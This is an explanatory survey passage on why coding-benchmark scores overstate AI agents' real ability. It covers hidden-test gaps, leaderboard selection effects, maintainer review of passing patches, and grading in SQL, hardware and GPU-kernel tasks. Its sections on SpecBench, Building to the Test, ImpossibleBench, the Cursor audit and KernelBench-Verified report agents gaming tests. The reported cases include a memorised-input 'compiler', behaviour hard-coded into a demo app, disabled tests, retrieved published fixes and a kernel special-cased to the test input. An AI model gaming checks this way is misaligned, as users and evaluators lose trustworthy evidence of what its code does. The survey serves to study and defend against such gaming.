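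*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may do both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The largest gaps grew with the size of the program, and giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably reduce them.

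Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but ordinary bugs also contribute to it. Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each feature has a 10% chance of a bug that appears only when the feature is used with others. A hidden test that combines three features will then pass about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), which leaves a gap of 27 points even though the agent has exploited nothing. Splitting a single set of tests at random into visible and hidden halves would help separate the two causes. The fake compiler would still fail the hidden half, while a program with only ordinary bugs would do nearly as well on both.

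A program can also have no gap and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents' libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The agents used the tests in eleven of these runs and scored 221 or 222 each time.

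In seven of the eleven, however, the agent had written some of the behaviour, such as sorting or resizing columns, directly into the demonstration app, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. More tests of the app would not have revealed the problem, so the researchers had to inspect the code. The experiment covered only one task and 18 runs, so it can't establish how common this is.

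### Tests as a training reward

Developers also use test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. If a wrong program passes, training reinforces the behavior that produced it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes ordinary false passes, which come from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits leaked information to pass.

A rare shortcut can spread quickly under this kind of training. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, and in 2% of its attempts it tries a shortcut that passes 60% of the time. The shortcut then accounts for about 20% of passing attempts. If each round of training makes the model behave as it did in its passing attempts, its use of the shortcut rises from 2% to about 20% after one round, 75% after two and 97% after three. Real training is more gradual and also improves the honest attempts, but the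 incentive remains as long as the shortcut passes more often than they do.

Ahmed and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks led frontier models to disable tests instead of improving the code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this tendency with tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often passed these tasks, and stronger models generally passed them more often.

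This is consistent with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps. SpecBench's tasks are possible, so a stronger model can build more of what the specification requires, whereas on an impossible task, better programming skill only helps it find a way around the tests.

### Looking up the fix

An agent with internet access can look for a published fix during the run instead of remembering it. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and has its own coding model, measured how often this happens by auditing 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A separate agent read the record of each run, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix. By its judgment, Opus had done so in 63% of the successful runs. The fix usually came from the public web, and less often from project history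 left in the task environment.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed environment. The harness removed the project's history before the agent started and restored it for grading. It also blocked network access, except for package downloads from approved sources. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

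Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks in that 63% without the published fix. It passed about 637 tasks in the open environment and had retrieved the fix for about 400 of them, but it passed only about 103 fewer tasks when the environment was sealed.

Sealing could also lower scores by cutting agents off from ordinary documentation. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests this effect is small, although an older model may use the web less.

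Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages. These are some of the results, with each model at the highest reasoning effort shown:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

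Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 scored above Opus 4.6 in the open environment but below it in the sealed one.

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, so the results were unfavorable to Cursor too. A bigger weakness is that Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent. The size of the problem also depends on the set-up. Attempts to find the answer became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, and SWE-bench has since removed later project history from its environments.

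CAIS independently found agents using both routes and blocked them in its copy of SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other routes.

An audit should also distinguish attempted shortcuts from successful ones. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding model, records separately whether an agent tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut could have changed the result. For instance, an agent that weakens one of the grading tests gains nothing if the harness replaces the test file before grading.

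### When looking things up is legitimate

Programmers routinely read documentation, search for error messages and study a project's history. A benchmark may reasonably measure how well agents do the same. If a newer version of a library already fixes a user's bug, finding that fix is usually better than writing another one.

Looking up the published fix is a problem when the score is meant to predict how an agent will handle bugs that nobody has solved. A fair rule is to allow whatever a developer could have consulted when the issue was new, including the documentation and earlier project history but not the later fix or the hidden tests. Cursor's sealed environment is stricter because it also blocks documentation on the web, so its scores may underrate an agent that uses documentation well. Tasks from private codebases largely avoid this problem, since an agent can have normal web access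 without finding the answer there.

### Picking the best of many equal systems

A published score can be too high even if every run was honest, because developers choose which system to publish. Suppose a team builds several versions of a scaffold that are all equally good, each with an 80% chance of solving any task. The team tests them on 500 tasks and reports the best result:

| Versions tested | Expected best score | Expected score of the winner on new tasks |
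|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 80.0% |

With ten versions, there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one scores 82% or more. The highest-scoring version was just lucky, and that luck won't carry over to new tasks.

The table assumes that the versions' results are independent. Related versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so choosing the highest scorer inflates the reported score less. If the correlation between any two scores is $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of small Qwen models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random draw and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects that way for one of the tests. For ten versions, these correlations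 would reduce the 2.7-point excess to 2.0 or 0.8 points.

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models head to head, then released the best. They calculate that 27 correlated variants call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strong the correlation is.

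The same effect inflates the top score on a public leaderboard, since the leader is the best of many entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on SWE-bench Verified, using a snapshot with 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks with replacement from the original 500, ranked the entries again, and compared the winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on all 500. After scaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points.

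That correction is small, but the top score often rises by less. It rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark couldn't determine. Their correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard, so any selection among unpublished versions would need a further correction.

### How feedback wears out a held-out set

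Hidden tests protect against this only for a while. If developers use the scores to decide what to build next, their later systems gradually adapt to the tests, even if nobody sees them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, demonstrate this with an attack on four general language-model benchmarks. They submit thousands of systems that assign each question at random to one of two models, then use the leaderboard's feedback to combine these systems by majority vote. The final system scores high because it has learned which model happens to do better on those questions, and much of its advantage disappears on new ones.

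*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that limits feedback. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so developers can't build on small gains that came from luck. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ (ignoring a small extra term), while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

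Heavy reuse of a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in which systems ranked much the same on fresh data. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements in a single score, which has the same effect as the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores, because a system can then be the best in many ways. But their attack needed up to 32,768 submissions, so it doesn't show that ordinary development causes the same damage.

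Public coding benchmarks can't use the Ladder, because anyone can download a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, run it as often as they like and study every failure. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that one agent solved 22.96% of new tasks from SWE-bench's own projects but only 18.89% from other projects, even though the other codebases were about a third of the size. The paper suggests that overfitting to SWE-bench may be the cause, but training on those well-known projects could have the same effect.

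Automatic tuning of scaffolds provides more direct evidence. In this method, called harness evolution, a model repeatedly rewrites the scaffold after seeing how earlier versions did. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When tuning and grading used the same tasks and the tuner saw the test results, the average score of three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The gain did not carry over to tasks not used for tuning, although with so few tasks, a gain of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. But five attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for five attempts during tuning, so extra attempts helped more than the new scaffolds did.

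Tuning can even make a scaffold worse elsewhere. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that gains on the tuning tasks sometimes became losses on a new benchmark.

The surest protection against overfitting is to keep some tasks out of development and use them only once. *Bad Genius* (2026) takes 51 hard tasks from the revised SWE-Bench Pro, uses 30 to develop and select scaffolds, and keeps 21 for the final evaluation. This removes the bias but makes the result less precise. On 21 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points if each task gets one run, so the final evaluation can confirm only a large improvement.

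## Whether code that passes tests is code people would use

Before merging a change into an open-source project, a maintainer reads it and may reject working code because, for example, it duplicates an existing function or is so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

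### Maintainers review the passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to look for false fails. Five models wrote the changes. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

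The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed tests, and asked them to overlook any missing tests because nobody had told the models to write them. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to something they would merge.

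The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, though, they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, since every human-written change passes the tests. Before this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the average test score. Afterwards, it was 24.2 points below. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

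| | AI-written | Human-written | AI as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Maintainer accepts | 23% | 68% | 34% |

The AI percentages are shares of all tasks, with changes that failed the tests counted as rejected. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the changes that passed the tests. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment.

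The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the baseline, 68% of 47 human changes, has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The gap would be about 16 points at one end of that interval and 30 at the other. METR also warns that maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

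### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the refusals into three main groups: changes that didn't properly solve the problem, changes that broke other code, and changes that worked but fell short on code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two groups are false passes, so better tests would narrow the gap.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were working changes with poor code quality, whereas 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing changes (61 and 60), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

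Changes that maintainers refused but considered nearly finished account for about a third of the unadjusted gap. When METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. The rest came from changes that needed more work.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's strictness.

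METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be zero. When only models that were the best available at release were included, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap suggestive at most.

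METR is more confident that test scores overstate the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers accepting the code. Both numbers are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and similar in length.

These results don't establish a ceiling on what the models could do, as METR acknowledges. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study used one scaffold and small bug fixes (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), and its newest model dates from September 2025. The 24-point gap is good evidence that a test score of 60% didn't mean 60% of issues were resolved to a maintainer's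 satisfaction, but subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake.

### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Hiring maintainers to read every change from every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards once so that software could apply them repeatedly. The first version of the resulting benchmark, FrontierCode, was released in June 2026 and has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

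The model receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Ordinary tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. FrontierCode adds several other checks:

- The harness runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes there would not have detected the problem.
- A scope check limits which files the change may touch and how large it may be.
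- A language model reads the change and grades qualities such as readability against written criteria.
- Where correct solutions may differ in details such as function names, a language model adapts the tests to the solution before running them. This is meant to avoid false fails like the one OpenAI found in the pylint task.

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop the maintainer from merging the change, or a non-blocker, which affects only the change's quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, a change that clears every blocker and earns 70% of the weight scores 0.7, while one that earns 90% but fails a blocker scores 0. Because a passing change can score less than 1, the average score is lower than the share of attempts that a maintainer would supposedly merge.

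One of the published tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the codebase. For a message of two lines, the maintainer wants this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

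```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will write half of the message to the file and the other half to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's version scores zero.

### Version 2.0 and the requirements nobody states

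Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original had missed.

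The new version also gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a competent engineer would infer. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a closely related part. A model that fixes only the reported bug does what the prompt asks, but users still have the other bug.

Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed, but by very different amounts:

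| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Extra blockers lower scores even if nothing else changes. A model that meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them in 70% of its attempts when there are seven and 60% when there are ten. A model's absolute FrontierCode score therefore depends heavily on how many blockers the maintainers chose. The choice of tasks matters just as much. In version 1.0, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

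The highest score so far on version 2.0 is 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's November comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The settings differed, with Fable at its second-highest reasoning effort and Carbon at medium. At its maximum effort, Fable scored lower and cost $44.70 per task.

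Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes an independently run version of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as large as 4.4 points, so even Fable's 6.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra might be due to the choice of tasks.

### Tests against rubrics

The best argument for rubrics is that tests can't detect some differences in code. The two versions of the `LOG_WARNING()` call produce identical output, so no test of the program's behaviour could distinguish them. But the difference may matter more than a rare bug to maintainers, who have to work with the code afterwards.

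Tests are easy to rerun and usually give the same program the same result. When the tests are public, outsiders can also find mistakes in them, as they did with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, so outsiders can't audit them this way. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info", while it labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

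Cognition's evidence for FrontierCode's accuracy is hard to assess. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they use the same figure for false passes and false failures together, compared with other leading benchmarks. They also don't report how often the language model that grades code quality agrees with the maintainer who wrote the criteria.

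Cognition acknowledges that rubrics are subjective and takes sensible precautions. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to see whether the scores distinguish them. Cognition's researchers solve a random selection of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

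These steps make a rubric consistent with its author's judgement, but another maintainer might judge differently. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. A written rubric applies one person's view to every model, so its precise score doesn't show this disagreement.

The two approaches clash most directly over unstated requirements. Auditors of SWE-Bench Pro counted a requirement missing from the instructions as a defect in the task, while FrontierCode includes such requirements on purpose. Each position is reasonable for some requirements. Anyone who reports a bug wants every instance of it fixed, and a good engineer would know to look for the others. The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker is more debatable. The prompt did ask for the new function wherever the code prints a warning, but the maintainer's objection concerns a change that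 nobody has made yet. Many maintainers would leave a comment and merge the code after a one-minute correction, yet it scores zero, the same as a change that doesn't work.

A practical way to check a rubric requirement is to give the prompt and the codebase to several engineers who haven't seen the rubric. If most of them meet the requirement without being told to, it's fair to block a model that doesn't. If they split, the requirement reflects a preference and should be a non-blocker or appear in the project's guidelines.

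### Maintainability and security as separate outcomes

Researchers can also measure particular qualities directly and report them beside the test score. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code, published between July 2021 and October 2026, and treated correctness, maintainability, security and efficiency as separate qualities. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve, so side effects mostly went unnoticed.

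Security is the easier of the two to test, because evaluators can attack the program. On BaxBench, a benchmark of server applications, working exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that security improved with general capability. But on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real codebases, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

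Poor maintainability shows up only when someone tries to change the code later, so there is no equivalent of an exploit to demonstrate it. SlopCodeBench simulates those changes by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse as the agents added to it. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects.

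Most studies use a cheaper method, static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it and counts warnings or measures complexity. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, use it in RAL-Bench, where models build whole applications from short descriptions. They score maintainability by comparing an analyser's index for the generated code, $g$, with its index for the reference project, $b$:

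$$M=\frac{g/b}{1+g/b}$$

Their security score, $S$, compares the numbers of high-risk warnings and reaches its maximum of 1 if the generated code has no more than the reference. These two scores go into an overall quality score along with robustness $R$, efficiency $E$ and resource use $U$:

$$0.36M+0.24S+0.16R+0.12E+0.12U$$

Code exactly as maintainable as the reference gets $M=0.5$, so a perfect copy of the reference project would score 0.82 overall. An application that does nothing would fail the robustness, efficiency and resource tests, but it would have no security warnings, and an analyser would probably rate its few lines as at least as maintainable as the reference. It would then score at least 0.42, about half the copy's score. Pan and colleagues report the five components separately, along with a functional score that was at most 45% for all 16 models they tested. They describe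 the quality measures as rough proxies that don't replace an expert's review.

Such proxies become less reliable once developers optimise for them. Kadam's review describes fixes that satisfied an analyser but not human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code during reinforcement learning because it scored well. In Kadam's own experiments, feeding an analyser's warnings back to a model led to fewer warnings, but a language model judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models tested.

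Kadam also compared 66 published techniques with a simpler method, which draws several samples and keeps the one that ranks best, giving heavy weight to the analyser's warnings. On the quality each technique was designed to improve, 22 did worse than this method and only one clearly beat it, about as many as chance would produce.

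## How grading changes from one programming domain to another

HumanEval can grade an answer by checking whether a function returned True or False. Other kinds of program are harder to check. A database query returns a table that depends on the data, a circuit produces new signals on every clock tick, and two correct scientific programs may return slightly different decimals. Benchmarks in these fields therefore need their own definitions of a correct answer, and each has its own false passes and false fails.

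### Database queries

In a text-to-SQL task, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard database language. The grader usually runs the model's query and a reference query on a test database and compares the rows they return.

Two different SQL queries can return the same rows by accident. If a question asks for people aged 34 or over and the model writes `age > 34` instead of `age >= 34`, the mistake goes unnoticed when nobody in the database is exactly 34. Comparing the queries themselves can reject correct answers, because there are many ways to write a correct query. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, studied 21 systems on the Spider benchmark, whose official metric compared queries clause by clause. The metric's false-fail rate was 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

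Their alternative compares query results on several databases. For each reference query, they made an average of 94 altered versions, for example by changing a number or dropping a condition. They then generated random databases that included values from the query and close variants, such as ages 34 and 35. They kept a database only if the reference query and an altered version returned different results on it, and earlier databases had failed to distinguish the two. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the altered versions from the reference queries, while 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%.

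*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turns the two queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for a database on which their results differ. For `id > 1` and `id > 2`, one row with an id of 2 is enough. The search covers only tables up to a chosen size, because no algorithm can decide whether two queries are equivalent in every case. On BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark, this stricter check lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by 11.3% to 14.2%.

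Many of the new failures were not caused by errors in the models' queries. One BIRD task is to find the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a blood test, where `-` and `+-` both count as normal. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its author presumably meant to exclude both values, but SQL treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only the first. A model's query that excluded both passed because it returned the same date of birth as the reference query on BIRD's database. SpotIt found a database on which the results differed, so it marked the model's correct query as wrong.

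Errors in the reference queries are common. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and had SQL experts make the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and 62.8% of the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries. One Spider question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers, which puts the location in northern Ukraine. For seven other Spider questions, an answer passes only if it leaves out quotation marks, a requirement not stated in the questions.

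An error in an example doesn't always change whether an answer is marked correct. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 random BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. On average, about 16 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The CHESS system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Some of CHESS's improvement may have come from clearer questions. Of its 26 new passes, 12 followed a correction to the reference query alone, and 14 were on examples where the researchers had also changed the question or its background notes. With only 100 questions, a gap of a few points in either ranking is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

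As with SWE-bench Verified, the number of errors found depends on the auditors' standards. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate review that corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in the BIRD development set, or 27%. Jin and colleagues found errors in 48% of their 100 examples from the same set, and the difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

### Hardware designs

VerilogEval, which NVIDIA researchers released in 2023, has 156 tasks in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits. Its harness simulates the model's circuit and a reference circuit on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

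Like other tests, simulation covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs.

Formal equivalence checking covers every possible input to a circuit. The checker connects the generated circuit and a reference circuit to the same inputs, and a solver searches for any input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent. Circuits with memory are harder to check because their output also depends on earlier inputs. A checker that examines only the first 100 clock cycles will miss a fault that appears only when a counter overflows after 65,536 cycles. RealBench, a 2025 benchmark built from open-source chip designs, uses both simulation and a formal checker.

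Equivalence checking can also reject a correct design. Many circuits have a "valid" signal that turns on when the result is ready. Until then the result wire can usually carry anything, so one design may hold it at zero while another leaves the previous result there. The checker will report this harmless difference unless it is set to compare results only when the signal is on. A simulation that compares the outputs on every cycle has the same problem, but a formal checker is more likely to find such differences because it searches for them.

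### Numerical and scientific code

Computers store most decimals with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0, while `(1e16 - 1e16) + 1` gives 1. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders may therefore give slightly different results.

Graders allow for this with a tolerance. If $r$ is the reference answer and $y$ is the program's answer, the program passes when

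$$|y-r|\le a+b\,|r|$$

where $a$ is a fixed allowance and $b$ is an allowance in proportion to the answer. SciCode, a 2024 benchmark of 80 research problems divided into 338 steps, uses a NumPy function, `allclose`, that applies this rule. Its default fixed allowance is $10^{-8}$, which is too generous for very small quantities. The radius of a hydrogen atom is about $5.3\times10^{-11}$ metres, so under the default settings a program that returned zero would pass. The same wrong answer would fail if the task used ångströms, in which the radius is 0.53.

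This kind of false pass occurs in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 machine-learning tasks. The model receives code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and tries to write a faster equivalent using kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The harness compares the outputs of the two versions on five random inputs.

One task applies softmax to a list of 393,216 numbers, turning them into positive fractions that add up to 1. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that the average output is only 0.0000025, but the check accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros always passes.

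To measure how much the check misses, Du and colleagues planted 7,384 bugs in correct kernels, all of which at least one valid input could expose. The official check missed 16.9% of them:

| Kind of bug | Planted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + instead of − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Boundary, such as skipping the last few items | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation between parallel threads | 400 | 27.8% |
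| Precision, such as adding in a less precise format | 271 | 78.6% |

The table leaves out two kinds of bugs with miss rates close to 15%. The overall rate depends on this mix of bugs, nearly half of which are arithmetic bugs that random inputs usually expose.

More extreme test inputs can make correct kernels fail. When a kernel adds 4,096 large positive and negative numbers, they mostly cancel out, so the total and the allowed error stay fairly small. But the rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs. Du and colleagues found that multiplying such inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail. When they reconstructed another team's published testing method, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Choosing inputs separately for each task worked better. Two inputs chosen this way exposed 94.8% of the bugs that hadn't been used to choose them, compared with 82.9% for the five official inputs.

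Checking each number separately can also miss a shared error. If 10,000 values are each 0.001 too high, all of them pass with a tolerance of 0.01, but their sum is off by 10. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-performance computing, acknowledges this limitation. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) accepts a kernel if a large enough share of its outputs is within tolerance, which allows a few outliers but puts almost no limit on how wrong they can be. Some kernels are meant to produce random results, so the benchmark runs them many times and checks whether each result comes up about as often as it should.

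### Performance code

A benchmark for fast code has to check correctness and measure speed. KernelBench combines the two in a metric called $\text{fast}_p$, the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as PyTorch. $\text{fast}_0$ is therefore the share of kernels that are correct, and $\text{fast}_1$ the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch.

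Weak correctness checks are especially harmful here, because the easiest way to save time is to skip the work. KernelBench's standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, left them unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that simply returned its input whenever the input had the same shape as the test input. The kernel passed with a reported 374-fold speedup. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that narrow tests had inflated KernelBench's correctness rates by 31 percentage points.

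The timing was also flawed. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, dozens of tasks finished so quickly that the time needed to start a kernel could hide differences between good and bad code. The revised version enlarged the ReLU task so that it takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. Some kernels also ran in a different GPU queue from the one being timed, so their measured times were too short.

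The laboratory recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used. A measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be wrong.

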